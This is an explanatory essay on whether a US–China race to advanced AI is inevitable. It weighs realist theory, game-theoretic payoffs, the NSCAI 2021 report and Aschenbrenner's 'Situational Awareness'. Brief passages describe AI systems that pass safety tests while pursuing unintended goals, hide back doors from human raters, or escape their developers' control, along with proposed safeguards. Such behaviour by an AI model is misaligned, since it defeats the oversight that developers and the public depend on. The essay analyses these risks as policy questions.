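# Arguments that a US–China race to advanced AI is inevitable

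## What "inevitable" means and the realist reasoning behind it

Many American officials, researchers and technology executives describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race between the United States and China. They usually see the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some also hold that the race is inevitable, so there is little point in debating whether to run it. Their reasoning tends to follow realism, a school of international relations theory that explains what states do by their power and their fear of one another.

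Three American documents are the usual sources for this view. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, urged the government in its final report (2021) to win a broad technology competition with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series "Situational Awareness" (2024) that the United States must reach superintelligence first, and by a comfortable margin. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an effort to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

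"Inevitable" can mean at least three things here. It can be a prediction that both states will race, a constraint that keeps either state from safely holding back alone, or a prescription that the United States must therefore win. These claims are easily confused, but they need different support. Evidence about budgets, chips and official plans bears on the prediction. The constraint concerns what would happen to a state that stopped, and it could be true even if nobody were racing yet. It covers only stopping alone, so a state that can't safely stop by itself might still be able to stop together with its rival. The prescription needs a further judgement that winning is possible and that its benefits would outweigh the harms, since a race could be certain and still be a mistake for both states.

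### Anarchy and relative gains

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave structural realism its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). According to John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist at the University of Chicago, Waltz's theory starts from two assumptions (Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*). The first is that states are the key actors and have no higher authority above them, a condition realists call anarchy. The second is that states want above all to survive. Since nobody will reliably rescue a state in trouble, each one has to look after itself and closely watches its position in the balance of power.

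A deal can make both parties richer and still be bad for one of them, because the party that gains more can turn the surplus into arms. States in Waltz's theory therefore consider relative gains, meaning who will gain more, and not just whether both will gain. For the same reason, Waltz objects to bandwagoning, in which a threatened state joins the threatening one to share the spoils. The dangerous partner takes the larger share, and the other ends up less safe than before. This reasoning doesn't depend on either state's form of government. The claim that the United States must build AGI first because China is authoritarian may be right, but it isn't a structural realist argument.

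Waltz's theory also supports the prediction less than its reputation suggests. He refused to assume that states act rationally. He thought great powers often behave foolishly and suffer for it in the international system, so states that follow successful practice tend to rise and the rest "fall by the wayside". Explaining what a particular state does, he argued, requires a separate theory of foreign policy. His own theory allows that a state may ignore the balance of power, though it will probably be worse off for doing so.

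Waltz held that a state that accumulates too much power drives others to combine against it, and he advised states to seek an "appropriate amount of power". An American attempt to gain permanent superiority in AI looks more like the bids for hegemony he warned against than the balancing he recommended. One could reply that superintelligence might put its owner beyond the reach of any coalition, but that is a claim about the technology, which realism can't establish.

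### The security dilemma and what eases it

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains how anarchy can set states against each other even when all of them are content with what they have. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. States mostly can't protect themselves without alarming others. Jervis's example is Britain, which needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, though such a navy was bound to menace any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off.

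Jervis thought the dilemma was more severe in some situations than in others, and he singled out two variables. One is whether defence is easier than attack. As an invented example, suppose that 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar a rival adds. One side adds a dollar, the other answers with 50 cents, the first responds with 25 cents, and the race dies out as the total added approaches two dollars. If it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the additions run $1, $1.50, $2.25 and keep growing.

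The other variable is whether a state can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Forts, for example, are defensive because they can't occupy territory. Jervis argued in 1978 that submarine-launched missiles were good for retaliating against cities but nearly useless for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it liked without forcing the other to respond. Land-based missiles could serve both defense and offense, so building more of them could force a response. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

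| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | Most dangerous: arms races likely, reasons to strike first | A dilemma, but states can often be secure together |
| **Arms can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; build-ups give warning | Safest: little reason to buy offensive arms |

Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous situation. Its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defence an overwhelming one. The great powers raced in good part because of this mistake, and Jervis thinks they would have been in the safest situation if their leaders had understood their weapons.

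Rivals have sometimes written the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons into a treaty. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. This left each side better able to defend itself than to attack the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses instead. Under nuclear deterrence, missile defenses are threatening because a state that can block retaliation can strike without fearing it. The political scientist Charles Glaser writes in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned such defenses to avoid a worsening arms race. Jervis concedes that such treaties have been rare, either because states don't always want their rivals to be secure or because offensive and defensive weapons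 are too hard to tell apart.

### Why realists disagree about arms races

Scholars usually class Waltz, Jervis and Glaser as defensive realists, who think that a state can have enough power and that pursuing more of it often backfires. Mearsheimer is the leading offensive realist. In a talk at the Wilson Center on *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he set out five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's long-term intentions, survival comes first, and states calculate rationally. He infers that states fear one another and can count only on themselves. They never feel they have enough power while others have a good deal of it, so any state that gets the chance will bid for hegemony, as *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, explains. Because Mearsheimer assumes rationality and Waltz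 does not, Mearsheimer's theory can be used to predict what states will do, as well as to warn what happens to states that act otherwise.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a state can learn about its rival's motives. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. Superior arms are the standard way to deter a greedy state, but they may frighten an insecure one into the build-up they were meant to discourage, and fear can lead each side to mistake the other's insecurity for greed. Mearsheimer replies that no state can be sure which kind it faces, least of all which kind it will face in ten years. Jervis partly agrees, because leaders change and no government can bind its successors. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can show benign motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive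 arms can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Where defence is strong, even greedy states buy defensive arms, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives.

Offensive realists have restated their case this year. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) disputes Jervis's line of theory, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer 2026) calls great-power competition endemic. A summary of the article in India's World quotes the line "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete."

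Even if offensive realists are right, it doesn't follow that great powers must race in every technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile-defence treaty in the middle of four decades of competition. An offensive realist can fairly reply that they gave up only a contest neither expected to win, but then the prospects of winning have to be shown case by case. Glaser takes roughly this approach in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004). He argues that a build-up is sometimes a state's best option, even if war may follow, and sometimes fits the state's circumstances badly and leaves it less secure. We can't tell from anarchy alone which of these describes AI.

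### Two sets of payoffs

In 1903 a British army memo considered railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and concluded that the balance of advantage lay with building. Jervis points out that the memo left out the case in which neither side builds.

A table of all four cases makes it harder to leave one out. The numbers below are invented and show one state's payoff in each case, where higher is better. The rival has the same payoffs.

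| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4 to a country and holding back is worth 3 if its rival holds back, and they are worth 1 and 0 if the rival races. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trusting the rival more doesn't change this. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average and holding back is worth 3*p*, so racing is better by 1 for every value of *p*.

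Now suppose that the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it in a hurry, and that this cuts the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2. Racing is now worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, while holding back is still worth 3*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A state that sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back expects 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence.

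If racing alone is worth 4 when it goes well and 0 when it ends in ruin, its expected value falls below the 3 of mutual restraint once the chance of ruin exceeds one in four. A side that expects its rival to hold back then does better by holding back too. If the danger also lowers the value of mutual racing below 0, which is the value of being the only one to stop, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

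The payoff of 0 for restraint alone matters just as much. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents felt that the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets built the bomb first. Inspection can help by warning a state in time to react. Suppose it raises the payoff of restraint alone from 0 to 0.5. In the stag hunt, a state then does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-third chance that its rival will too, down from one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing still has the higher payoff after the same change.

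Repetition can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. If each round has a one-half chance of being followed by another, and one betrayal ends restraint for good, steady mutual restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total. Racing now brings 4, and the mutual racing that follows adds 1, for a total of 5. But this works only if there can be a next round. A decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, would end the game after one play.

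### What realism needs before it yields an AI race

To get from realism to an unavoidable AI race takes four more premises.

The realist argument assumes that the first state to build advanced AI will gain a large and lasting advantage. If a laggard can catch up, or stay safe while behind, restraint is less risky and states are under less pressure to race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts the extreme version of this assumption. He argues that AGI will give no state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect shield against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test either in realistic conditions and the defender has decoys, randomisation and other means of delivery. His argument doesn't rule out large economic and conventional military gains. Karl Mueller, in the same collection,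 warns that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a false belief in a decisive advantage could have the same effect as a real one, much as false beliefs about the advantage of attacking did in 1914.

The inevitability argument requires that agreements to hold back be impossible to verify, because a state that could verify them would not have to choose between racing and trusting its rival. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give this premise considerable support. They argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and enforce markers, such as distinct hardware, that set military systems apart. This proposal applies Jervis's second variable to policy, but the markers would not by themselves reveal whether a civilian laboratory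 was about to build AGI.

The prediction that both states will race requires the rival to be racing already or about to start. Whether the constraint also requires this depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if its rival does not, while in the stag hunt, its best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. Mearsheimer's point that intentions are uncertain cannot replace evidence about China's programme, because intentions are still uncertain when *p* is 0.7.

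Finally, the realist argument requires the danger from the technology itself to be small compared with the danger of losing. Realists have mostly written about weapons that threaten the other side. They have had less reason to consider one that might harm its owner because its builders failed at alignment. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could even be safer, because it would shorten the period in which states misjudge each other's progress. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the stakes rise as AI becomes more capable. If he is right, the risk from the technology grows with the speed of the race, so states can't treat it as fixed when they weigh it against the danger of losing.

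## The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021)

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to consider how to advance AI for national security, and told it to study competitiveness and ways to sustain the country's technological advantage, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. The mandate also covered ethics, the risks of military use and trends in international cooperation, but Congress assumed the United States should stay ahead and didn't ask the commission whether it should race China.

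Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the fifteen commissioners, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were also members. Their companies sold cloud computing to the government, and the commission recommended that the government spend more on it. This conflict of interest is a reason to check each step of the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Schmidt later co-wrote a paper arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

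### The argument for winning

NSCAI's *Final Report* argues that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. It concludes that AI will bring enormous power to the companies and countries that make good use of it.

The commissioners then claim that advances in AI "build on themselves" and give a significant, lasting advantage to whoever develops the technology first. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, had explained one way this could happen. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms, and the better product attracts still more users, until a few platforms dominate. This is a reasonable account of search engines and social media, but it is less convincing for weapons, because an army doesn't gain users by having a better drone.

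The claim is also hard to reconcile with the commissioners' view that AI is often open-source and spreads quickly. If rivals can soon copy an advance, being first is worth less. Schmidt and Work partly answer this in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where they argue that cheap tools spread, but the biggest breakthroughs need so much data and computing power that only a few large companies and powerful states may be able to make them. That doesn't show that the first to make a breakthrough will keep the lead for long.

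The commissioners thought China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. China had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world by 2030. American companies were competing for market share, and the commissioners didn't expect even the largest to match the resources of the Chinese state. They concluded that the government had to organise to win, with a new Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president to run the effort.

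NSCAI recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Schmidt and Work were especially worried about chips because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. They suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip production and expected total federal spending on AI to reach "hundreds of billions".

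The report gives more space to the prescription that the United States must win than to either of the other two meanings of "inevitable". It supports the prediction by citing China's plans and spending. To support the constraint, the commissioners argue that people can't react fast enough to stop drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks directed by AI, so defending without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". This is a good argument against the United States giving up military AI on its own, but it doesn't rule out giving up some kinds of it together with China. The commission's views on treaties are therefore important.

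### Where the commission departs from realism

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the NSCAI report, lists China's advances in language processing and facial recognition, its investments and its research, and then states, "None of this would concern us from a national security perspective," except that an authoritarian party that threatens American interests rules the country. By this reasoning, a friendly and democratic China with the same laboratories would pose no security problem. Structural realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer would disagree, because they would worry about any country that was catching up with the United States in a technology this powerful. Glaser might accept part of the reasoning, but he would want evidence that China was greedy and not merely insecure.

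If the danger comes from the Chinese government's character and conduct, the race depends on politics and isn't a permanent result of anarchy among states. That makes it less inevitable in principle but may also make it harder to settle, because China could agree to limit a weapon but is unlikely to change its regime in return for American restraint.

The commission also did not treat every Chinese gain as an American loss. It called ties between the two countries' researchers and markets "often mutually beneficial" and warned that cutting them could harm Americans. It preferred "targeted disentanglement", which would restrict trade and research only in sectors critical to security. The commissioners did reason about relative gains in chips, caring more about how far behind China's chips would be than about how good American ones were. Elsewhere they were willing to let both countries benefit.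 They proposed a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology, where the two governments would seek joint work on problems such as climate change and raise complaints about particular uses of AI.

The race the commissioners describe has no finish line, and they say it isn't like the race to the moon. It covers AI together with biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics, energy storage and other fields. AGI is a very small part of it. The January draft loosely described AGI as an attempt to extend AI beyond narrow expertise. It judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", though it wanted the United States to keep working towards them. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, part of the final report, has a passage on more general AI under the same heading as the draft's. In a competition without an end, the two countries deal with each other repeatedly, which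 can sustain some restraint. The commissioners' case for urgency therefore can't be used unchanged to support a sprint to AGI.

### The case against banning autonomous weapons

The commission discussed arms control most fully in chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It opposed a global treaty against weapons that use AI or act autonomously, for three main reasons.

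States had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The commissioners doubted that anyone could write one that was clear and didn't overly constrain weapons the United States already had. The second requirement is a matter of policy, since a definition broad enough to cover Chinese weapons may well cover American ones too.

Verification was the harder problem. Whether a drone picks its own targets depends on its software, so inspectors would need access to the code at short notice. States would refuse, because anyone who sees a weapon's code may learn how to defeat it. This is an extreme case of Jervis's second variable, because two drones could look identical and differ only in their software.

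The commissioners also expected promises from Russia and China to be "empty ones", so that a ban would mostly bind countries that obey international law. To show recklessness, they cited poorly performing robotic ground vehicles that Russia had sent into combat in Syria, and a Chinese drone, the Blowfish A3, whose maker advertises autonomous lethal strikes. These examples show a willingness to use or sell such weapons when no treaty forbids it, but they are weaker evidence of what either state would do under a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports the commissioners better, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

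Critics in the arms-control and human-rights communities objected mainly on other grounds. They doubted that fully autonomous weapons could be trusted to obey the laws of war, for instance by telling soldiers from civilians (Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). The commissioners replied that well-designed and tested weapons could do so under a human commander, and might even reduce mistakes. If the critics are right, a ban would be more valuable but no easier to verify.

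NSCAI limited its conclusion to what was possible "at present". It left open the regulation of particular weapons once inspectors could check compliance, and urged the government to fund research on how to do so. A weapon might, for example, keep tamper-proof records of its actions for inspectors to examine if they suspected a violation. The argument also does not cover the whole race to AGI. Training the largest AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, and chips are physical objects that the commissioners thought the United States could control at the border. Counting chips may be easier than reading a missile's code. A treaty on AGI would still have to deal with breakout, a sudden dash for the forbidden capability, which Aschenbrenner later made central to his case.

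### A pledge without verification

In the same chapter, the commissioners recommended that the United States declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers to do the same. No one could verify such an agreement. Russia had reportedly installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch decisions, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make the pledge.

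NSCAI defended the idea as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". It argued that states would have less reason to automate their arsenals if they were confident that others were not doing so. But such confidence makes no difference in a true prisoner's dilemma. The situation NSCAI describes is closer to a stag hunt, where a promise can help even without inspection.

The same reasoning probably doesn't support a promise about autonomous weapons, because the incentives to cheat are different. A state that secretly fields faster autonomous weapons may win battles with them. Secretly letting a computer launch its missiles would gain it little and risk an accidental nuclear war. Verification matters most when a state stands to gain from cheating, so the commission's objection to a ban on autonomous weapons doesn't show that every AI agreement between rivals would need inspections.

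In their notes, the commissioners acknowledged gaps in the pledge. A government might automate launches because it trusts machines more than its own officers, whatever other countries promise. The commissioners also wanted AI to help detect incoming missiles, so a president who kept the final decision could still act on a machine's false alarm.

China has since accepted the principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024. The commissioners had been unsure that China would agree to this, and it did so without any inspections. However, the statement didn't include Russia, and there is no sign that either government gave up anything it had wanted to build. The statement is good evidence that the two rivals can agree on AI where their interests coincide, but not that they would give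 up an advantage.

Official talks have moved slowly. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, officials at economic talks in New York discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

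According to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs". The agreement to open a communication channel resembles the commission's 2021 proposal for rules on incidents between autonomous military systems, which was modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country may build, so the dialogue does little to change the argument about restraint.

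### Safety as justified confidence

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the seventh chapter of the NSCAI report, sets out the commissioners' approach to safety. The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard and means having good grounds to believe that a system will work as intended. The more heavily people depend on the system, the stronger those grounds must be. Officials who use AI should be able to answer the question "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

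The commission noted that AI systems often fail in conditions they weren't built for, and that these failures are hard to predict. To make systems more robust, it recommended stress tests, constant monitoring and designs that contain the damage when one component fails. It wanted human judgment to remain central, but people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, so agencies would have to study how people and machines work together and train staff accordingly. For accountability, the commission wanted every important security agency to have a senior official responsible for AI, along with audits, reviews of high-risk systems and ways for employees to raise concerns.

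The commission's case for making AI reliable was largely practical. If AI systems often failed, it argued, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. Safety work would then speed up adoption, since a military that tests well can adopt AI sooner and use it more. This argument works for a target-recognition program that confuses trucks with tanks, because its users will notice and stop trusting it. It works less well for a system that performs impressively and passes its tests but pursues something its developers didn't intend, because people would be glad to adopt it. The commission's call for research into how AI systems reach their results is relevant to this problem of alignment, but its framework is mainly about systems that fail to do their job.

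The commissioners also recognized that competition could push states to field untested weapons and leave people less time to oversee them. They applied this warning mostly to Russia and China, and judged that existing Pentagon procedures could keep American weapons safe. Yet in chapter 7 they wrote that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing for AI. Elsewhere they gave the armed forces until 2025 to be ready to use AI. If the new tests took longer, the Pentagon would have to miss the deadline or field systems without the confidence the commission had asked for.

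## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner rested his whole case for racing on AGI, to which NSCAI's commissioners had given very little space. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and in June he published a 165-page series of essays. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that he had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He was acting on his own forecast and stood to gain if other investors came to share it.

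In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and calls this inevitable whether or not it turns out well. He applies the word to this government project rather than to the wider race with China, which he considers it a duty to win. He calls his outlook "AGI realism" in *V. Parting Thoughts*, but he doesn't derive it from realist theory. He means that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead and that the dangers are real.

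### From AGI to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a narrower test than matching people at nearly all mental tasks. The computing power behind the largest models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms added a similar gain, for a combined improvement of about tenfold a year. OpenAI's models had advanced from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

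Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion once AI systems can do AI research. He imagines a hundred million automated researchers making a decade's progress in a year and producing superintelligence by 2030. If they then worked on weapons, they might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead would be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally need three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender. The coalition had no such advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

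At the pace he assumes, a year's lead in superintelligence is worth more than ten years of ordinary military progress, so a lead of two or three years would create a gap like the one between the coalition and Iraq. The comparison gives much less support to his claim that a few months might be enough. Two months would be worth roughly two years of ordinary progress, and armies often fight well with equipment two years out of date. For such short leads, he relies on what the first superintelligences might do straight away, such as hacking an enemy's forces to cripple them, and he claims only that this is plausible.

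Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile fired. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which defenders stopped 99% of some 300 missiles, as a hint of what is possible. The same interception rate against as many nuclear missiles would let three through, which would deter most governments. His argument therefore requires far better defences, and leaders willing to risk their cities on a system that, as Fearon points out, nobody could test realistically.

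### How China could compete

Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American laboratories. He thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its AI technology.

Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though Aschenbrenner judged Huawei's version two to three times worse in performance for the money. He argued that China could afford this because making the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. Electricity would be scarcer than chips. The largest training cluster might need 100 gigawatts, but China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

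Aschenbrenner saw algorithms as America's main advantage, perhaps worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought security at the laboratories was so poor that China could take the key ideas, or steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion. He therefore wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, build its clusters at home and bring the work under government control.

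Aschenbrenner predicts only what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI. He allows that its leaders might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, and says he doesn't know their intentions. He still wants the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. Planning for the worst is sensible when the precautions threaten nobody, as with guarding a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model). It is riskier when the precautions would themselves alarm China.

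### Why he expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments took AGI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to break out of any treaty and would suspect the other of preparing to do so.

He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If each side keeps 5,000 and one secretly builds 500 more, the cheater gains almost nothing, because the other side can still retaliate. If both had disarmed completely, the same 500 warheads would give the cheater a nuclear monopoly. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble complete disarmament, since neither side would have any protection from the other's superintelligence.

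The strength of this objection depends on how long the dash would take and how soon the rival would notice. Aschenbrenner's estimate that the largest clusters will need 100 gigawatts weakens his case, because nobody can hide a building project of that size from satellites. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar point in *The Manhattan Trap* about the huge data centres that superintelligence would require. They concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. A country that already had giant data centres for civilian use could also quickly switch them to a forbidden training run. Breakout is therefore a serious objection to a treaty that limits only how states use their data centres, but a weaker one if the treaty limits the data centres themselves.

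### A lead as a margin for safety

Aschenbrenner takes alignment more seriously than the NSCAI commissioners did. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he explains that developers steer models largely by having people rate the models' behaviour and reinforcing what the raters approve of. This stops working when raters can't judge the behaviour. If a model writes a million lines of code in a language it has invented, no human rater can tell whether the code contains a back door.

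Aschenbrenner thinks the alignment problem is solvable and expects developers to muddle through in two stages. They would first align systems somewhat smarter than people, using tools that detect lying from a model's internal workings and AI assistants that help human supervisors. They would then use those systems to align more powerful successors. He also wants safeguards in case alignment fails, such as keeping the systems on computers cut off from the internet. He fears the speed of progress, because the step from human-level to vastly superhuman systems might take less than a year. He would worry most if the safety tests looked fine but nobody quite understood them.

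At that point a government might want to stop for, say, six months. A country with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead afterwards, but one with a 2-month lead would be 4 months behind, so it would probably not stop. Aschenbrenner therefore regards a large lead as the main, and perhaps the only, hope for safety.

The calculation assumes that six months is enough to solve the problem. If it took three years, even a two-year lead would fall a year short. The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps working at the same pace and that the leader uses any of its lead for safety.

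Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and give up pursuing superintelligence itself. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option.

This is the kind of bandwagoning Waltz objected to. China would have to trust every later US president to keep the promise, even though each could destroy China's nuclear forces. China might still sign if it had lost the race, but it would have every reason to avoid losing.

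### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Critics argue that essays like this help to create the race they predict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, but warn that it may feel compelled to try if American talk of a race takes hold. An official in Beijing could read Aschenbrenner's essay as a plan to gain the power to disarm China and then set the terms of peace. Under a security dilemma, that would give China a good reason to start the programme Aschenbrenner fears.

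He answers that China will recognize the importance of AI anyway, as AI revenues grow rapidly and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. This is a good reason to expect heavy Chinese investment in AI, but a weaker one to expect a race to superintelligence regardless of what Washington says or does. Aschenbrenner himself wrote partly to change US policy.

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that those premises make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, and states are well informed and want above all to survive, then a rival that saw the United States getting close would have a strong reason to attack American data centres. The rival might not attack if it hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would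 be very hard. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety.

Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expects strong incentives for first strikes, wants the government to defend the data centres, and intends his deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. However, he would offer the deal only once victory was clear, and the temptation to attack would be greatest before then. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. They find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, especially while leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This doesn't help Aschenbrenner's argument much, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence also have little reason to race for it.

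The same premises make it more likely that the winner loses control of its AI. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for anyone to catch up, which is also when developers have the least time to make their controls work. Aschenbrenner agrees that this speed is dangerous, but he thinks the United States can build up a long lead first.

Both sets of critics add that an American monopoly could end American democracy. Aschenbrenner responds by trusting the institutions that already restrain the armed forces, including courts, elected officials and generals who refuse illegal orders. But an American president with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would not need those generals, and Aschenbrenner also warns that such soldiers would free a Chinese dictator from any fear of a coup or revolt.

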